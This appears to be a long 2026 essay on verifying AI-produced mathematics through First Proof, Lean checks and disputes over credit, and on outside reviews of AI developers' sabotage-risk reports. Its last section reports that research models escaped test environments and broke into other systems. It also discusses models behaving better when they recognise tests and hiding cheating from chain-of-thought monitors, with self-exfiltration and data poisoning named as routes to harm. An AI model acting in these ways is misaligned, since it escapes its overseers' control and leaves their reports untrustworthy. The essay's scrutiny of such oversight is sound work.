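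| Moonshot Harness | UCLA | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton University | 1 | $1,014 |

The UCLA team, which included Tao, built its harness around ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The harness cost 41 times as much to run as the plain model and passed the same five problems. It may still help on other problems, but its builders would have struggled to notice this result if they had tested it only on the problems they used to develop it.

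Some of the errors were easy to miss. In a proof about random processes, ChatGPT cited a real theorem but claimed that it held everywhere, when it held only almost everywhere (with possible exceptions of zero probability). The whole argument depended on that difference, and Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble finding the mistake. On a geometry problem, the same model derived the answer from a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove, citing an earlier paper that contained no such theorem.

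The referees also caught failures of attribution that a check for correctness would have missed. Three systems solved problem 2 by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. Two of them copied his arguments, and even his labels, without citing him. One referee, evidently Schwartz, found it "pretty shocking that mine is not" among the cited papers. Someone whose work a system has copied is well qualified to notice the copying but is not a neutral reader.

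Mathematicians have a stake in these results too, because many would prefer their skills to stay scarce. Writing down their expectations in advance makes it harder for them to belittle a success afterwards. Schwartz had written that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own, and none of the systems produced one. ProofCouncil did solve problem 5, which had taken its contributors four to five weeks and a mix of specialists. The system's argument was novel and gave a somewhat stronger intermediate result than theirs, and all three referees judged the solution essentially flawless.

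Even awarding a pass required judgement about what counts as an answer. Problem 3 asks for which probabilities a certain inequality holds, and the contributors could prove it only for values up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil passed by proving it for a different set of values and finding counterexamples for others. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, calls the threshold for passing "somewhat murky".

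The referees still seem to have agreed more often than conference reviewers do. According to most of the published summaries, they were unanimous on whether a solution should pass, whereas the two NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of papers. It is easier to judge whether a proof is correct than whether a paper deserves acceptance at a conference. The First Proof referees also met in one building and could ask one another mathematical questions, so their opinions were not fully independent.

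The referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had produced each one, but the editors could see this when they settled the final verdicts. This left little room for favouritism, because the project published the referees' reports and the editors' reasoning, so readers can look for cases in which the editors overruled the referees.

Technical faults also matter more when a system gets only one attempt. Repeated errors in OpenAI's service left ProofCouncil without an answer to problem 6. The Princeton team reported that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted at least four calls to its model, so Momus's single pass may understate what it can do.

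*ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that its system solved six of nine problems, while plain ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four. This count excludes a tenth problem, which ChatGPT solved and on which ProofCouncil crashed. With that problem included, the score is six to five. The team's choice to exclude it therefore doubled the system's lead from one problem to two, even though outsiders did all the grading. Excluding a technical failure is defensible, especially as the paper discloses it, and ProofCouncil might well have solved the problem, since it uses the same model.

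### The third batch

First Proof ran its third batch in October 2026, testing five systems on ten new problems with human solutions of up to 12 pages. Thirty reviewers again graded anonymous solutions, this time scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

ProofCouncil got nine problems right, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven. MerLean, another harness built around OpenAI's models, got four, and Anthropic's entry, Siege, got three. Humanize, a harness for the downloadable model Kimi K3, got none. Every problem had at least one correct solution. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and Astra's cost $36, according to First Proof (2026).

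The organisers wanted to discourage confident wrong answers, so they introduced negative scores. Correctness ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for no submission, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct, as *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains. Suppose a system has a probability *p* of being completely right and is otherwise completely wrong. Its expected score for answering is

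*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1,

so it should answer only if *p* is above 50%.

Each system therefore had to judge its own work. Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. Astra answered all ten and got seven right. By declining, Siege avoided the risk of penalties on those five problems, but the answers it submitted were no more reliable than Astra's. With so few answers, this is only weak evidence that Siege judged its own proofs poorly.

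First Proof's announcement credits ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model with two more correct answers each than in June. For ProofCouncil, that increase is correct only if the June total includes the problem it never answered, since the editors had passed six of its answers. Ten problems are too few to measure progress precisely. If two models each had a 60% chance of solving any given problem, the second would solve at least two more problems than the first about a quarter of the time. The contributors also changed between the batches, and the problems may have been easier or harder.

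All of Humanize's submissions contained major errors, and the reviewers considered it generally less capable than the best model of December 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI had estimated that downloadable models were only about four months behind across general benchmarks. The First Proof result fits CAISI's finding that some Chinese models did worse on its private tests than on public ones. But it comes from one model in one team's harness. First Proof plans to test downloadable models separately in its next batch, in January 2027, to find out how they fail.

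Attribution improved, but less than one might expect from the correctness results. Reviewers found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition.

Once the organisers publish the answers, the problems can no longer serve as a blind test for new systems. Developers can still use them, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* does so to test its own harness. That test kept the official answers from the system, but a second language model graded the results by comparing them with the published answers, without reviewing the proofs. Scores obtained this way are not comparable with the referees' scores.

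### Referees, private models and donations

Checking the proofs takes far more effort than producing them. In June, 30 referees met for two days to grade 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. At that rate, the ten answers that ChatGPT produced for $117 took about 15 days of work to assess. The organisers paid the referees, but one organiser, Lauren Williams of Harvard, told Howlett that grading AI solutions is "kind of a painful, thankless task". Software that verifies formal proofs could do some of this work, but the systems in June wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

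The project also tests only public models or harnesses built on them. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers turned down offers to test companies' most advanced internal models. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that this excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in June. Williams said a public service should test what the public can use. The rule also lets other mathematicians rerun the tests. But a company's most ambitious claims often concern models it has not released, and those claims are the hardest for outsiders to check. CASP let DeepMind enter a system nobody else could run. First Proof could likewise test a private model if the company let the organisers operate it, as Mohammed Abouzaid, another organiser, suggested after the first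 batch.

Tao's warning about methods also applies to public models. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey Tao co-wrote with the rest of the UCLA team and others, argues that a test should assess the whole process behind a proof, including the tools, the computing budget and any human intervention. First Proof publishes almost all of this, except the inner workings of the companies' models. But the systems' conditions differed in the third batch, where three of the five could search the web. Searching would not have revealed the unpublished proofs, but it could have helped with citations.

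Anthropic and OpenAI have both donated to First Proof, which had asked for donations from companies whose systems it was considering testing. This is a weakness in a third-party evaluation. The organisers reduced it by accepting only unconditional donations, using none of the money to pay the editors, and raising other funds from foundations. The results are also somewhat reassuring, since Anthropic's system came fourth out of five in October and an academic team has beaten OpenAI's own entry in both formal rounds. The greater risk is that organisers who need another donation next year will hesitate to impose a rule the companies dislike, such as requiring them to enter their internal models.

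Because outsiders set the questions, this kind of test can't measure whether a system produces good questions of its own. Abouzaid and colleagues consider coming up with good questions at least as important to mathematics as proving theorems, but they have no concrete proposal for testing it. Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organisers, told Moskowitz that a colleague had used AI to generate 100 research questions over a few months, and that one of them was really good.

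## AI-produced mathematics: what a proof checker settles and what experts must judge

If an AI system also writes its proof in a formal language, a proof checker can do part of the work that First Proof's referees did by hand, and the result doesn't depend on who built the system. But the checker can't show whether a theorem is new, whether it matters or who deserves credit for it.

### What Lean certifies

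Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A formal proof in Lean comes about as follows:

1. Somebody writes the theorem's statement in Lean's language, where every term has a definition built from more basic ones.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof in the same language.
3. Lean checks that each step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from its axioms, the definitions and theorems it has already checked.
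4. Lean accepts the proof only if every step passes.

Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour and ran to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

When Lean accepts a proof, that is very strong evidence that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but Lean is software and can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, mentions a bug in Lean's logic. An author can also add axioms, and the proof then depends on those axioms being true.

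A more common problem is that the formal statement may not match the announced result. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Xena gives a two-line version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement but would reject any proof of it.

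Mistakes that make a theorem too easy are more dangerous. Suppose a mistake in the definitions requires *n* to be both greater than 2 and less than 2. No such number exists, so the statement has no cases to prove, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

A mathematician who knows Lean would notice this in a short statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. In October 2026, Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the formal statement means. They include definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptions that fit no general pattern. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

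Xena treats the proof as the best evidence that the definitions are right. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition would often drop a real group from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a definition that was too broad could still go unnoticed.

An announcement can also claim more than the formal proof covers. In early December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, so calculus works differently on them. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many such spaces, but the Lean proof doesn't cover that claim.

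### Correct results that were less new than they sounded

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted on X that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the best-known list of these problems, replied that GPT-5 had only found solutions already in the literature. Bloom listed a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

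Finding the old papers was useful, and nobody had shown that the solutions in them were wrong. The claim failed because those solutions were not new. Lean couldn't have prevented this mistake, because a formal copy of an old proof passes its check just as a new proof does. Asking Bloom before the announcement probably would have prevented it.

By May 2026, OpenAI was consulting mathematicians before it announced a major result on the unit-distance problem, which asks how many pairs of dots on a page can be exactly one inch apart. Nine dots in a line give eight pairs, while a three-by-three grid gives 12. In 1946 Erdős used a more finely spaced grid to do slightly better for large numbers of dots, and conjectured that no arrangement could improve on it. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the conjecture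 by building a grid in a higher dimension and flattening it onto the page.

OpenAI asked several mathematicians to verify the proof, and they wrote up their comments without its direct involvement. The evaluation was still commissioned, because OpenAI chose the experts and showed them only an edited version of the model's reasoning. But their comments are fairly credible because they include criticism.

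Timothy Gowers of Cambridge wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to this standard. But several of the experts thought a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have taught mathematicians more than the counterexample did. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard said that very similar ideas already existed in papers the model had not credited. She also thought the assembled experts would have found the counterexample themselves if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the model's answer. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, agreed that the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new.

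The company was less careful that August, when it announced ten more results and wrote that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Specialists found that two of the most exciting results relied on recent ideas without proper credit, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. One, about how tightly balls can fit into a box in 1,000 or more dimensions, depended on an argument from a 2016 paper co-written by Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University. The other, in group theory, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI corrected its wording.

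Miller accused the company of research misconduct, though he is not a neutral judge of whether it should have cited him. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the group theory ideas, and he blamed the company's publicity. All ten results came with Lean proofs, and the complaints were not about their correctness. OpenAI's mistake was in how it described the history of the problems, which Lean doesn't check.

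### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity *u* changes under pressure *p*, viscosity *ν* and an outside force *f*. For a fluid that can't be compressed, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = *ν*Δ*u* − ∇*p* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for determining whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. The official problem description lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. Under statements A and B, the flow always stays smooth if no outside force acts on it (*f* = 0). Under statements C and D, the flow breaks down for some smooth starting flow and some smooth force.

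OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, presents a proof of statements C and D in the official problem description. About 10,000 AI agents working together found a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth force, speeds up without limit in a finite time. The search took 88 hours, and producing and checking the Lean version of the proof took another 17.

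This settles the question as the Clay Institute wrote it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, was thrilled that it was solved.

But Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that most experts leave out the force on the fluid when they state the problem, and had assumed it didn't affect whether a flow could break down. OpenAI's example depends on the force completely, because a fluid at rest stays at rest unless a force acts on it. It isn't clear whether anyone can extend the method to the unforced equations, so some mathematicians may feel that the problem they cared about is still open.

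OpenAI answers that the force stays smooth and the fluid's energy stays finite, so the breakdown comes from the fluid's own motion and not from an infinite force. This shows that the example isn't trivial, but it doesn't show that an unforced flow can break down. The company also reported an unforced breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe fluids with no viscosity, and the objection doesn't apply to that result.

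Novelty is easier to assess, because Quanta Magazine describes what people had already done. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down, but the combined force was not smooth enough to meet the Clay Institute's conditions. OpenAI's system kept the force smooth. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

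The most bitter dispute concerns Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had spent about a year developing the same approach, using models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. By August 22 they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can break down under a force. OpenAI started its own effort on September 1, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems.

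Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI focused on forcing only after learning of the pair's work. He also asked whether the company's model had seen his private prompts to Codex, an OpenAI programming tool. OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It says it cannot rule out, but considers unlikely, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler equations. The two sides also give different accounts of their private conversations about authorship, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026).

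Lean can't determine whether the model found a proof alone or had help from somebody's private notes, because the proof is equally valid either way. The relevant evidence is in OpenAI's prompts, logs and training data. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge its prompts, but they couldn't tell from those alone what the model had learned in training.

The origin of the proof also affects what it shows about the model's ability. OpenAI says that it gave all four statements to separate groups of agents, so it didn't tell all of them to look for a breakdown under a force. Even so, a credible rumour that a problem has been solved helps a company decide where to spend millions of dollars on computing. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on hearing that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem: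 "We were curious if ours could do it too."

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On September 21, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It released the details on October 6 in 722 manuscripts reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

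OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it reported at least some progress on about 9% of them. The failures don't weaken any proof that Lean has accepted, because a formal proof's correctness doesn't depend on how many other attempts failed. A benchmark score, by contrast, becomes less believable if the developer picked it from many attempts.

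The number of problems a model attempts strongly affects how reliable its published proofs are when nobody has formalized them. Suppose the model solves 360 of 4,000 problems correctly, and on 1% of the other 3,640 it writes a wrong proof that the company's own review fails to catch. The company then publishes about 36 wrong results along with the 360 correct ones, so about one result in 11 is wrong. This can happen even if the reviewers are very careful, because they have so many failed attempts to catch.

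About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. Xena counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that dates from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a journalist who saw a famous conjecture with a Lean file could easily conclude that Lean had checked the proof.

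### Who pays for the checking

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing used for an average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. At First Proof's rate of about a day and a half of expert time per solution, reviewing 722 manuscripts would take one mathematician about 1,100 days, or around five working years. The true figure could be lower because many of the manuscripts concern the same problem, or higher because some may be much longer than First Proof's solutions.

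Even running Lean can take more computing power than an outside expert has. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the author's computer ran out of memory. The author needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to run the check, and Anthropic provided one. Anyone can repeat a machine check in principle, but here the outsider depended on the developer for the hardware.

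In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration warning that competition between AI companies could damage the subject. OpenAI then approached several researchers about setting up an external advisory board. The researchers decided instead to form an independent group of nine, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI).

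AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, would shift much of the work to the companies. It asks them to search the literature for related ideas, write readable proofs and formalize them as far as possible. For each result, they should publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. They should also disclose how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve. If nobody yet understands a proof, the company should help pay for the work of understanding it, and existing nonprofit institutions should decide how to spend the money.

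AGMAI's members take no payment. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that they have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from confidentiality requirements. But AGMAI only advises companies on how to release results. It doesn't certify proofs and has no power over what a company does.

Its advice seems to have had some effect. When OpenAI released its ten results in August, Willison (2026) noticed that the company had not disclosed how many problems its model had tried without success. In October, a week after AGMAI asked for this information, OpenAI published the number of attempts, but it published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

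OpenAI also refused AGMAI's first request, which was to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use. It replied that it needs to test its internal models to develop better tools for science. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) accused the company of deriving its legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring the group's central position, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

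The accusation is partly fair, since OpenAI cites the group's advice prominently in its announcement. But AGMAI had expected companies to continue and wrote most of its recommendations for that situation. If companies granted its request to stop, mathematicians wouldn't have to check results they never asked for, but true theorems that some of them would like to use would be delayed.

In October, OpenAI promised to fund workshops and conferences on major AI results, without naming an amount. These events would help people understand the proofs, but the funding won't necessarily cover the work of searching for errors and missing citations. The 32 participants in a Harvard meeting that month expected some of the burden to fall on universities. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends new ways of evaluating research and acknowledges that many of the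 changes may temporarily create more work for faculty. It also recommends that formal proofs supplement existing mathematical practice, under the guidance of subject experts.

### Yang–Mills and a test that was too weak

Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists have long used its quantum version without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In October 2026, OpenAI announced such a proof, in both a Lean version and a written version. The written version is 1,147 pages long, according to *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026).

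The company took its result to a panel of five experts in theoretical and mathematical physics, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the Clay Institute's official description of the Yang–Mills problem. The panel checked whether the definitions and statements in the formal proof matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They did not have to go through the proof line by line, because Lean had done that.

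Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem OpenAI first proposed for judging its result was "a bit too weak". It didn't establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory, because a proof that some theory with certain properties exists could be about a different theory with the same properties. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed.

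OpenAI was therefore right about its result, but the test it proposed would not have justified the claim. Seeing that the test was inadequate required people who knew which properties distinguish Yang–Mills theory from related theories, and rerunning Lean on the original theorem would not have revealed the problem.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof relies on. The proof leaves half of the prize problem open, because the Clay Institute also requires a proof of a "mass gap", meaning that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero.

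The committee kept OpenAI's material private while reviewing it. On November 12, Linford reported that the committee had affirmed the Lean version but that the written proof was still unreleased. Other physicists had to trust five people whom OpenAI had chosen, and many objected. The committee defended a short delay because it lets experts explain what a proof does and doesn't establish, and in this case they had found something worth explaining. But on November 25 the committee accepted that such a policy should come from an open discussion among physicists, and it released all the remaining material that day, marked as unassessed.

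### What still depends on the company's word

Once Lean has accepted a proof and experts have confirmed that the statement is the right one, nobody needs to take OpenAI's word that the theorem is true. For the October manuscripts without Lean code, readers still have to trust the company or check the proofs themselves.

So far, OpenAI has judged the correctness of its results better than their novelty. It withdrew only three of its 722 manuscripts, all within a day, and the Yang–Mills proof passed tests harder than the company's own. But it presented old solutions to Erdős problems as new and overlooked recent progress on problems it announced in August, and both mistakes made its models look more impressive. These are only a handful of cases, and a missing citation is easier to notice than an error deep in a long proof. Still, the pattern fits the idea that engineers are better placed to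 check a result than to know whether it is new.

Outsiders corrected both of those mistakes using published papers. They can't use published papers to check OpenAI's account of how it found a proof, including what hints people gave the model and whether its training data included somebody else's unpublished work. If OpenAI published the prompts and logs, outsiders could check some of this. Releasing the model would let mathematicians test whether it can solve similar problems without OpenAI's help, although a later version might have been trained on the published proofs. OpenAI said in October that it was working towards a responsible release of the model.

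## Outside reviews of developers' safety claims

A claim that a model is safe to release is harder to check than a published proof, which a mathematician can check without the author's help. Most of the evidence about the model's safety stays inside the company, including details of the training, records of what the model did when employees used it, and tests of unreleased versions.

Outsiders learn little about rare disasters by waiting to see whether anything goes wrong. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to carry a 1% or a 0.01% yearly risk of catastrophe. After a year without a catastrophe, the reader should raise the probability of the lower figure from 50% to only about 50.2%. A company also has a lot to lose from a bad finding, which can delay a release or require expensive safeguards.

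*Who checks what AI can do?*, a commentary by Holz in *Science*, argues that the most important findings about advanced AI are also the hardest to verify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this but argues that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened. That may go slightly too far, since the organisations that were broken into have their own records, though these would show only the break-in, not what the model was trying to do or how many similar attempts had failed.

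Testing the finished model from outside also leaves gaps. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, not just the model. And a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Apollo, which tests models for signs that they are working against their developers, was preparing to place its own staff inside AI companies when it wrote this. The gaps are still real, and METR encountered the third in its first full review of a company's safety case.

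### Anthropic's pilot report and METR's review

In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on whether its models might commit sabotage, meaning actions they take on their own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report with a review by its own staff and another by METR.

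The report went through nine ways in which the model Claude Opus 4 could cause harm, such as poisoning the training data of a future model or copying itself out of the company's computers. It also made three general claims:

1. Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of work on its own.
2. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
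3. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, samples of data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold. It also answered written questions and let METR talk to some of its staff. The review took about ten weeks, and Anthropic had already released the models.

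METR agreed with the conclusion and with the claim that each of the nine routes to harm contributed little risk. It only "mostly" agreed with the second and third claims. Anthropic had argued that a deceptive model would have to plan its deception in its written chain of thought, where monitors could see it. METR replied that deception might not need a written plan. If training punishes a model whenever it writes about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. It could also learn to recognise tests without writing about them, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring.

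METR still thought this unlikely to lead to significant risk, largely because Opus 4 had such limited abilities. This conclusion depended more on the model's weakness than on proof that it was well-behaved, so the same argument would not apply to a more capable model.

The review's most useful result came from a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that training had put no pressure on the model to make its chain of thought look innocent. Anthropic first indicated that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The original answer had favoured Anthropic's case, since this kind of pressure makes the chain of thought a less reliable guide to what a model is doing.

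The mistake came to light because METR asked a good question and Anthropic corrected its own answer, not because METR examined the training itself. This is evidence that outside questions can improve an honest company's work, but the same procedure would have done little against a company that repeated its first answer.

To guard against that, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen their employer's answers. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, who said nothing substantially inconsistent with the checklist. If one in five relevant employees knew that an answer was false and would admit it, METR would have an 80% chance of missing the false answer after interviewing one employee chosen at random, and about an 11% chance after interviewing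 ten.

Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement. METR reports that both sides understood this as a check for confidential information, and that Anthropic made no changes. METR also judged the redactions in Anthropic's report to be reasonable. But it could not publish the company's answers to the checklist, so readers know the questions but have to rely on METR's account of the answers.

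Readers also saw only the end of a long exchange. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant and nine minor. METR attributes much of the drop to improvements in Anthropic's report. A review should lead to such improvements, but publishing only the final version makes the company's first attempt look better than it was. In 2026, METR addressed this by publishing two versions of some reviews, one assessing Anthropic's report as METR first received it and the other assessing the report with the changes METR expected.

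### Right conclusions on weak evidence

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its two major objections this time were that Anthropic had not examined closely enough whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests, and that Anthropic had little evidence that the model's abilities stopped short of a dangerous level. METR rated itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic.

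Anthropic privately told METR that there were methodological problems in a set of experiments measuring how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic thought the published scores were probably too high. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but also slightly reduced its confidence in the report, because other experiments might contain errors that nobody had caught. An outsider who saw only the published scores could not have made either adjustment.

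METR was harsher about the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with automated research. The company's main evidence was the survey of 16 employees described earlier, in which it followed up only with those whose answers pointed towards danger. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found further problems. The most reassuring answer available was that the model had less than a 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. All 16 employees could have chosen that answer while believing the chance was 40%, which is not very low. A heading in the survey also referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards the answer the company wanted.

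Anthropic had also written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) learned from Anthropic that one of the five people the company had questioned again never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. One answer out of 16 would not have changed much, but the mistake favoured the company, and outsiders found it only because Anthropic gave them the details.

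METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a field of research. Thousands of customers would have been keen to show off a model that could replace a research team, so months of use are good evidence about ability, though poor evidence about rare disasters. Anthropic did not have the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model.

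Outside reviewers' access has varied a lot. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal version of its August report. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk from AI agents working inside their companies.

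### The verdict without the evidence

From August to October 2026, METR carried out its deepest review inside a company, to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

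Anthropic has promised to treat a doubling of its research pace as a warning threshold if AI is plausibly the cause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company publicly reported in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate only slightly under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely an overestimate than an underestimate, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

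Both versions can be accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But someone reading the public version would think the company was safely below the threshold, while someone reading the private one would conclude that nobody could tell. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

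METR's estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has met the threshold. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on Anthropic's index of general ability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has met the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

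Most readers cannot weigh these views properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. It reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

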